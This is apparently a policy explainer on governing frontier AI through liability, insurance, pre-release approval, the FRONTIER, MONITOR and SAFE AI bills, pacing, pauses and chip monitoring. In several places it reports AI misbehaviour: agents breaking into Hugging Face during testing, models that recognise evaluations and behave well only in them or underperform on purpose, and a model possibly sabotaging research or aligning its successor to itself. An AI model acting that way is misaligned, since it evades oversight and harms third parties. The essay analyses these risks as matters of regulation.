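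The scheme also depends on small accidents being a good sign of large ones. A company might eliminate the small accidents without reducing the danger of disaster. If q fell to 1 in 100, the right charge would rise to $100 billion, and a court that kept charging $10 billion would collect a tenth of what it should. If some kind of disaster gave no warning, there would be no earlier accident to bring to court. Even Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, could pay the full charge in this example only if warning accidents happened at least once in 1,500 times.

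American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be valid. An award of $10 billion for a $5 million loss would be 2,000 times the loss. A legislature could instead make the company pay a penalty to the state, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Causation, proof and bankruptcy

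Victims have to show that a particular company's model caused their harm, which may be difficult if someone else contributed, such as a criminal who asked for the model's help or a customer who removed its safeguards. New York's law expressly lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible. Trout thinks that if AI agents from several companies caused a financial crash together, courts would be unlikely to hold any of the developers liable without significant changes to the law.

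The developer also holds most of the evidence. A hospital whose records disappeared can't easily find out what an agent did or what its developer's tests had shown. A new EU directive on product liability reduces this problem for software sold from December 9, 2026. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their property, but not purely financial losses. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

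Heavier liability could make companies less open. Anthropic voluntarily searched its old test transcripts for accidents and published what it found. A company that expected to pay $10 billion for each accident it found would have a strong reason not to look. It might also have its lawyers run every investigation, because courts often can't force a company to hand over confidential legal advice. To keep both liability and openness, legislators could reduce what a company owes if it reports an accident promptly.

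A company can also go bankrupt before it has paid the damages it owes. OpenAI or Anthropic could pay a $10 billion award, but a startup worth $2 billion could pay only a fifth of it. Its owners would keep whatever they had already taken out of the business. A larger company might try to limit its liability in the same way by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

### Compulsory insurance

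A duty to carry insurance would make some money available whether or not the company survived. It could also make an accident less likely. Suppose a startup worth $5 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $60 million. Without insurance, it can lose only $5 billion, so the precaution saves it an expected $25 million and isn't worth buying. If it had full insurance at a fair price, it would pay a premium of $200 million, and the precaution would cut this by $100 million.

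The startup buys the precaution only if the insurer can tell whether it has done so. Otherwise, insurance gives a company less reason to avoid accidents because it won't have to pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to control it by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each loss, setting safety conditions and refusing to cover the worst risks. American car insurers also jointly fund an institute that tests the safety of new cars.

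*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. It finds a stronger case for regulation by insurance in catastrophes that hurt outsiders than in ordinary product accidents, where insurers have less to add because customers already punish developers whose products often fail. Existing policies also seem to cover most of the small losses that AI has caused so far, such as copyright claims, although insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI.

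Large policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harms and failures of critical infrastructure. Companies are also badly placed to manage such risks. People tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and most executives will have changed jobs before a rare disaster happens. Safety research that might prevent one also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. An insurer covering several developers could fund such research and keep more of the benefit, because it would save on claims from all of them.

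Trout thinks insurers are better at judging rare dangers because that is their business and because regulators check that they could survive a very bad year. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year, which means an insurer should fail about once in 200 years.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or other financial guarantee against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. But Trout describes insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that helped policyholders hide information. The US government's terrorism insurance program charges nearly flat rates, and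 one comparison with other rich countries suggests the program has made insurers less careful.

AI insurers would have very little history on which to base their prices, and not enough money to cover the worst cases. Commercial insurers will cover about $20 billion, which is 0.2% of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster. Trout replies that the precautions against a $20 billion accident would also lower the chance of a larger one. That is plausible for better monitoring of agents, but less so for dangers that appear only in much more capable models.

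Weil's proposal could partly fill this gap, because insurers can cover $10 billion in extra damages. Weil would have the insurance pay only after a company had used up its own assets, so the company would still have something to lose. Legislators would also have to change other laws, since California and New York don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear unless the law requires it. The paper recommends that the law require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophes. It rejects a broad requirement that would let companies buy cheap policies for routine losses. Trout's proposal would also bar developers from relying on an insurer that they own outright. Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer for all of these developers, perhaps a mutual owned by its policyholders. Operators of American nuclear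 plants similarly share the cost of a large accident. Trout's employer could gain from such a law, though it didn't fund the research.

If the law required insurance and only one insurer offered it, that insurer could stop a developer from operating by refusing coverage. The insurer would have much of the power of a licensing agency, but voters would have no control over it. If the developers owned the insurer together, they would be judging one another's safety.

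## Testing and approval before release

Pre-release approval, also called licensing, bars a company from releasing a model until a public authority permits it, so a model that nobody can show to be safe stays unreleased. Without licensing, a sole insurer might hold this power to block releases.

### The parts of an approval regime

An approval law first has to identify the models that need approval. A threshold based on computing or spending can identify new models, but developers keep changing their models after release. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act required a report on every "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If an approval law used the same wording and each review took 30 days, a company that improved its model every month would be under review all year, unless it could argue that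 no single change was substantial.

An AI law could leave testing of the model to its developer, as drug laws do, or assign it to government staff or private organizations. Testers need a version without safety filters as well as the finished product, because it shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around the filters.

The standard is probably the hardest part to write. A drug regulator weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. The standard could limit what a model can do, how often its safeguards fail or the estimated chance of a disaster. None of these is easy to measure, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the company's own thresholds. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition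 including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set the standards. Officials might still borrow from the companies' frameworks, since few others have tried to write one.

The law must also settle what happens if the authority does nothing. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but can then go ahead unless officials object. An understaffed agency would hold up safe models under the drug rule and let dangerous ones through under the merger rule. The American agency most likely to do this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier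 AI* (2026) warns that a release gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

A company whose model fails testing will want to appeal. A year-long appeal would leave the model out of date even if the company won, but leaving it on sale until the ruling may allow it to cause harm. A law could let a block take effect immediately but make it lapse within weeks unless the agency defended it with evidence at a hearing.

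An approval rule that applies only at release also does not cover what happens earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal training and security tests. The coalition therefore asked in its letter for models to be examined before they are deployed "both internally and externally". Even that might be too late, depending on what counts as internal deployment. To cover the Hugging Face attack, a law would probably have to require a check before a company gives a model in training any route to the internet. That would mean many more checks, because a developer trains and tests many versions for each one it sells.

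### How Washington came to approve models in 2026

The United States acquired something close to an approval regime in 2026 without passing a law. For months the Trump administration had dismissed worries about AI and national security and mostly tried to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

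In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, three days after Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale, the Commerce Department's export-control order took the company's two most advanced models off the market until July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

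No published rule required OpenAI to agree, but developers that have seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days have good reason to treat a request as an order. Lawfare's October analysis called the result a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues likewise think a bill requiring approval would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

Critics object that no statute or published rule governs the system. A developer can't look up which models need clearance, what tests they must pass, how long officials may take or where to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model went on sale because it passed its tests or because the company had connections in the White House. The lack of rules may also slow approvals, since Stern found that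 approval times for medical devices fell once the regulator published objective guidelines.

The administration can fairly reply that it acted within days while Congress had passed nothing, and that Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks. Such speed is an advantage in an emergency. But outsiders cannot judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm until officials explain what they feared and what had changed by July 1.

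### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports. Hashim and colleagues consider three of them serious attempts to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

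| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Testers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government may block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block a release |
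| Limits on capability growth | None | None | CAISI may require them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

FRONTIER is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and reached the House on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version had three tiers. All frontier developers had to publish reports on their models, large ones also had to tell the government about catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and very large ones also had to submit to private verification. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 100-day violation could cost $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum.

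Much of the July text depended on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, points out that the bill created this position in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, license the verifiers and write the rules on their conflicts of interest. This would let the rules keep up with the technology. But the Commerce Secretary would choose the official, so an administration that disliked the law could appoint someone who did little.

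MONITOR is stricter about release because a company would need approval even if nobody had found anything wrong with its model. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but SAFE, not MONITOR, would put government evaluators there to test models before either internal or external deployment.

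SAFE's liability rule for unintended actions would fit the Hugging Face attack well. The bill's most far-reaching provision would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the computing and other inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

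SAFE's sponsors published an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but if companies produce two generations of models a year, three would arrive before those standards applied.

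The three bills now agree on state law. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

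None of the bills is close to becoming law. SAFE is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic published its own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. The plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most of the startups that David Sacks worried about when he criticized the company's later draft bill.

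Under the plan, developers would test their models, publish the results and regular risk reports, and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review. The government could "block or deter" deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The plan doesn't require approval for every model, so developers could release a model unless officials stepped in. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also made the plan its minimum for any federal law that would override state laws.

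The draft bill that leaked in October was narrower than the June plan, although a company spokesperson said it represented the June proposals. The June plan named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI systems automating AI research, which could make the other three worse. The draft would have allowed a block only for the first three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to be imminent, which would exclude most concerns about automated research. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it, which is a long time when a danger is imminent.

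### Private verifiers

Under both FRONTIER and MONITOR, private verifiers licensed by the government would test the models. In the House's June draft, for example, CAISI would decide how much risk was acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Verifiers would monitor the models continuously and report at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. The auditors in September's White House accord, by contrast, need no license.

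Supporters think private verifiers could keep up with the technology better than an agency could. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that backs the idea. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said he wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Competing verifiers could try different methods, while a mistake by a single regulator would affect the whole industry.

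Dean Ball proposed a gentler version in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. That could attract developers without creating a licensing agency, but if a certifier made a mistake, the victims might have nobody to sue. The Institute for Security and Technology takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", would give a developer's other obligations consequences.

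Private verification works badly when companies choose and pay the people who check them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

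Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The Gujarat evidence suggests that this rule is too weak, because an evaluator that wants the same customer next year still has a reason to please it. The problem is worse in a small market. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so an evaluator with two of them as customers could lose half its income by offending one. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are so few companies to check.

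Government testers would have other problems. CAISI would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and its evaluators would work for the department that improvised the June withdrawal. A legislature could combine the two systems by having the government assign private verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers, much as the Gujarat researchers did.

### When most blocks are mistakes

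Even an honest and well-funded tester will make errors. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which two are dangerous. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones:

Dangerous models flagged: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

Safe models flagged: 0.1 × 98 = 9.8

If the authority blocks every flagged model, it will block about 11 on average, and only 14% of those will be dangerous. It will also miss an average of 0.4 dangerous models. Safe models are so common in this example that a modest error rate among them produces most of the flags. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

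A regime with this record could still be worthwhile. It blocks about six safe models for each dangerous one. If each mistaken block costs the developer three months of extra sales, or $1.7 billion in the earlier example based on Anthropic's revenue, then stopping one dangerous model costs about $10 billion. That is more than the damage prevented if "dangerous" means likely to do $500 million in damage, the lower limit for a critical harm in SB 1047. If it means capable of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the blocks are worth their cost when a dangerous model would have at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. Delays would also hurt customers. If the total cost were ten times the developer's, the chance would have to be at least about 1 in 100.

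The authority can also reduce the harm from its mistakes by retesting flagged models before blocking them. If the second test were independent and had the same error rates, about 1.3 dangerous models and one safe one would fail both. More than half of the blocks would then be right, and most of the flagged safe models would be delayed by only a few weeks. But the number of dangerous models that got through would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7. In practice, two tests are rarely independent, and a model that wrongly passes one will often pass the other for the same reason.

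The results depend heavily on how many models are dangerous. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, the same tests would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag eight, so two-thirds of the blocked models would be dangerous. A regime that looks wasteful for today's models might therefore be sensible for much more capable ones, even if the tests didn't improve. But a regulator would have trouble learning what share of models is dangerous, because it couldn't observe whether a blocked model would have been harmless after release.

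### Models that recognize tests

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American regulators approved the cars for years, even though some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI model might pass its tests in a similar way without anybody designing it to cheat, if training taught it to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

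Models already often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model would behave worse outside tests, but it makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

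Suppose that half of the dangerous models the tests would have caught now detect the tests and pass. The catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, while the tests still flag 9.8 safe models by mistake for every 100 models tested, so only about 8% of blocked models are dangerous. Approval also becomes less informative. A model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before testing. For an approved model, that chance was about 0.5% with the original tests and is now about 1.3%. Customers who assumed that approved models were safe might take fewer precautions, and some could end up worse off than with no approval at all.

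The problem is most serious for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will deceive its developer. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen only needs the model to try its hardest, although a model that recognized the test might deliberately do badly. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by building them from records of real use. They can also watch models doing ordinary work, where there is no test to recognize. This is a good argument for having SAFE's evaluators inside the companies, provided they can see how the companies use their own models and can keep watching after a release.

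## Slowing or stopping development

Pre-release approval governs what a company may sell, but the company can go on training its next model in the meantime. Some people therefore want to limit development itself. Their proposals fall into three groups:

| | What it forbids | What would end it | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Raising capabilities faster than an agreed rate, or faster than safeguards improve | Nothing fixed, since the limit can rise over time | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and many AI company employees |
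| Pause | Training models beyond the current frontier | A date or a safety condition | The signers of a 2023 open letter, Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Prohibition | Building superintelligence | Proof of safety and public consent, or nothing | The signers of a 2025 statement, Sanders |

A pause and a prohibition can look identical at first, but they put the burden of persuasion on different sides. A six-month pause ends unless its supporters can renew it, while a prohibition stays in place until people who want to build superintelligence persuade everyone else to lift it.

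The Future of Life Institute made the best-known call for a pause in March 2023, when its open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major developer stopped. Elon Musk signed it and announced xAI within four months. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has called for both a pause and a ban. In December 2025 he also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, which would limit developers' future computing power but let them keep training with the computing power they already had.

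The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no way to judge whether either condition has been met. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe to build, some signers would probably accept that as a consensus and others would strongly object.

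The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was much milder. Its more than 1,200 signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that pacing would require (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea but said it would be needed "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). By September, Amodei thought that point had come. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast.

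### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, turns this into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives a fairly full account of its five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
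2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, must test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government may block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators must have roughly the same access inside each company as its employees.
4. A "speed limit" must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors without human involvement.
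5. The law must moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training is the biggest step beyond a release gate. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Michael Parekh (2026) thinks that this power, combined with the fifth principle, comes close to a license to train, which an agency could refuse even without an imminent risk. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have allowed a block only for an imminent risk.

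In September Amodei suggested moderating progress by either limiting the computing companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they let a developer speed up by making its models safer. That is an advantage over a flat cap on computing. But an agency might have as much trouble as Anthropic did telling whether a model had crossed a threshold.

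Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This would give people time to study a model before it could influence its successors. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a longer wait, perhaps nine months, partly to delay when a model could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. Some experts doubt the danger. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

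Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Pacing depends on that claim, because if more time wouldn't make superintelligence safe, slowing down would only postpone the disaster.

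### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse.

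These steps go further than the restraint Anthropic showed with Mythos in April, because a training delay slows the development of more capable models. It is also a sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

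Anthropic's 14-day wait is less convincing. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days, more than four times as long. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment that may grow longer, but the company can also shorten it. The gap is roughly what one would expect if competition limits what a company will do alone, which is Amodei's own argument for a law.

### What a delay means at the current pace

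METR's estimates give a rough way to compare these delays. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Over t months, the time horizon therefore grows by a factor of

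2^(t/3.6)

| Period | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold |
| Six weeks | 1.3-fold |
| 60 days | 1.5-fold |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold |
| Nine months | 5.7-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold |

Public models now reach about 27 hours. At this rate they would reach 48 hours in 90 days. In 18 months, which is how long most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take to start, they would reach 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

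A waiting period slows development less than the complete halt shown in the table, and burdens companies less, because researchers can keep working with older models. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If the company lost all that help for 90 days, it would still make about 45 days' progress at its current pace. Under a waiting period, it would lose only the extra help its newest model provides over the previous one, so a 90-day wait might delay it by a few weeks.

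The doubling time itself looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But even a 10% change would move the 32-fold figure to between about 23 and 47. The trend has also changed before. METR (2026) originally found a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean only a sixfold increase in 18 months. Its January update used measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest.

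It is much less clear that other abilities grow at this rate. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is harder for a computer to check whether a research question was well chosen. Real work may also be messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI's models managed and 41 times those Google's managed, and the gap was growing.

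Doublings of an AI system's time horizon also don't all take the same effort. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into danger. A model whose time horizon doubles might be no better at designing a pathogen, or it might gain the one skill it had lacked to do so.

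### Chips as the point of control

A government that wants to stop a training run has to know about it. Code and ideas are easy to hide, but the most advanced chips are scarce, expensive and physical. Belfield points out that many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

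Belfield would start with domestic regulation. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need permission, much as companies do for a rocket launch. Data centers would report how they use their chips. In one version, an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. If a secret run occupied 5% of a data center's chips, puzzles sent to 100 chips would have a 99% chance of reaching at least one chip used in the run.

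An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then align national rules and monitor whether countries followed them. Belfield would back it with a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the best chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would trace its owners and make random checks. Later chips might have built-in features that help show their location.

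Inspectors could use such a system to verify where chips are and whether they are in use, but would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate answers, which can look like serving customers. A limit on the pace of AI research would be even harder to check from outside, because a developer could break it on chips it had properly declared. Evaluators inside the company would have to judge whether an agent repairing software was also improving the next model.

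Secret projects are the obvious danger. Iraq belonged to the nuclear treaty and accepted inspections, yet ran a hidden weapons program until 1991. With the illustrative chip used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, which would be hard but not impossible to hide. Better training methods make hiding easier because they reduce the number of chips needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the same result would take about 1,000 chips after 40 months, and these could fit on one floor of an ordinary data center. Belfield accepts that major algorithmic improvements, or better ways of spreading training over many sites, would weaken the case for the whole scheme.

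This is a much bigger problem for a prohibition than for pacing. Under pacing, the computing threshold can rise, because regulators only want to watch the most advanced models. A prohibition on a fixed capability would need a threshold that kept falling until it covered machines that universities and small companies own. Chip controls could therefore enforce a halt for some years, but keeping it for decades would probably also require limits on research and much more intrusive inspections.

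Belfield also expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. At METR's doubling rate, three years is enough time for ten doublings. A government that wanted the option of stopping development would have to start counting chips well before it decided to stop, which is the sensible part of the employees' letter.

### What delay costs people now living

A delay postpones whatever good AI would do, and some people would die waiting for it. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" makes this loss look trivial by counting future generations. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examined a trade-off between faster growth and extinction risk that doesn't depend on counting future generations.

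In the simplest version, AI raises everyone's consumption by g each year and carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk if

g > δv

Jones sets v at about six for people today. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, a year of AI brings a gain of 10% against an expected loss of 6%, so people should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should never start.

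People value their lives more as they grow richer, so at some point the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its appeal. If every doubling of income is worth the same amount (logarithmic utility), society should run AI for 40 years, which would raise incomes 55-fold and carry about a 33% chance of extinction. If extra money loses its appeal faster, as many economists think it does, the right period falls to about four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. In that case, even unlimited wealth would justify no more than a one-in-seven chance of everyone dying.

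Longer lives could justify a greater risk of extinction than extra wealth could. Suppose AI cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount the future by 1% a year. The discounted value of a remaining life would rise from 50 years to about 67, so someone who cared only about staying alive should accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange. Extra wealth justifies less risk because it has diminishing returns, whereas in this case people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

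Jones's basic choice is between running AI and shutting it off, while a pause is meant to make later development safer. The same mortality figures give a rough estimate of how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. A one-year delay would expose each person to an extra 0.5% chance of dying, so it would have to lower extinction risk by more than half a percentage point. A 90-day delay would have to lower it by about 0.12 points. Both thresholds would be higher if lost growth were included and lower if AI took decades to improve medicine. A short delay that lets developers repair a known fault could easily meet its threshold, but an 18-month pause in which nobody learned much would not.

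### Rivals and sudden catch-up

Jones's model has a single decision-maker, but real developers compete with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain by cooperating. A U.S. law can solve this problem among American companies but can't bind Chinese ones, although the Chinese government has promised its own safety standards.

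Amodei proposes combining American rules with strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection of model weights. These measures would help sustain a modest slowdown, but they fit poorly with Belfield's treaty, which offers chips as the reward for accepting inspections. If the United States intended to withhold chips anyway, China would gain little by letting inspectors in. Export controls can protect a lead for some years, but an agreement to stop would have to give China a reason to join.

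A pause could also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a law forbade large training runs for 18 months, but chipmakers kept producing, so developers' computing power grew fourfold a year. Suppose also that methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated. When the law lapsed, the largest possible run would have eight times the computing power, and each operation would achieve almost five times as much. Developers could increase effective computing power 38-fold at once instead of in several smaller steps, and people would lose the chance to learn from the models in between.

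The jump would probably be smaller than that. Companies that couldn't train new models would buy fewer chips, and researchers improve their methods largely by running experiments that the pause might forbid. Even the full jump would only bring developers to where they would have been without the pause. But the jump would still make the end of a pause dangerous, especially if several companies had trained staff and full data centers ready to start on the same date. A law could reduce the danger by raising the limit in steps and requiring a safety review at each step.
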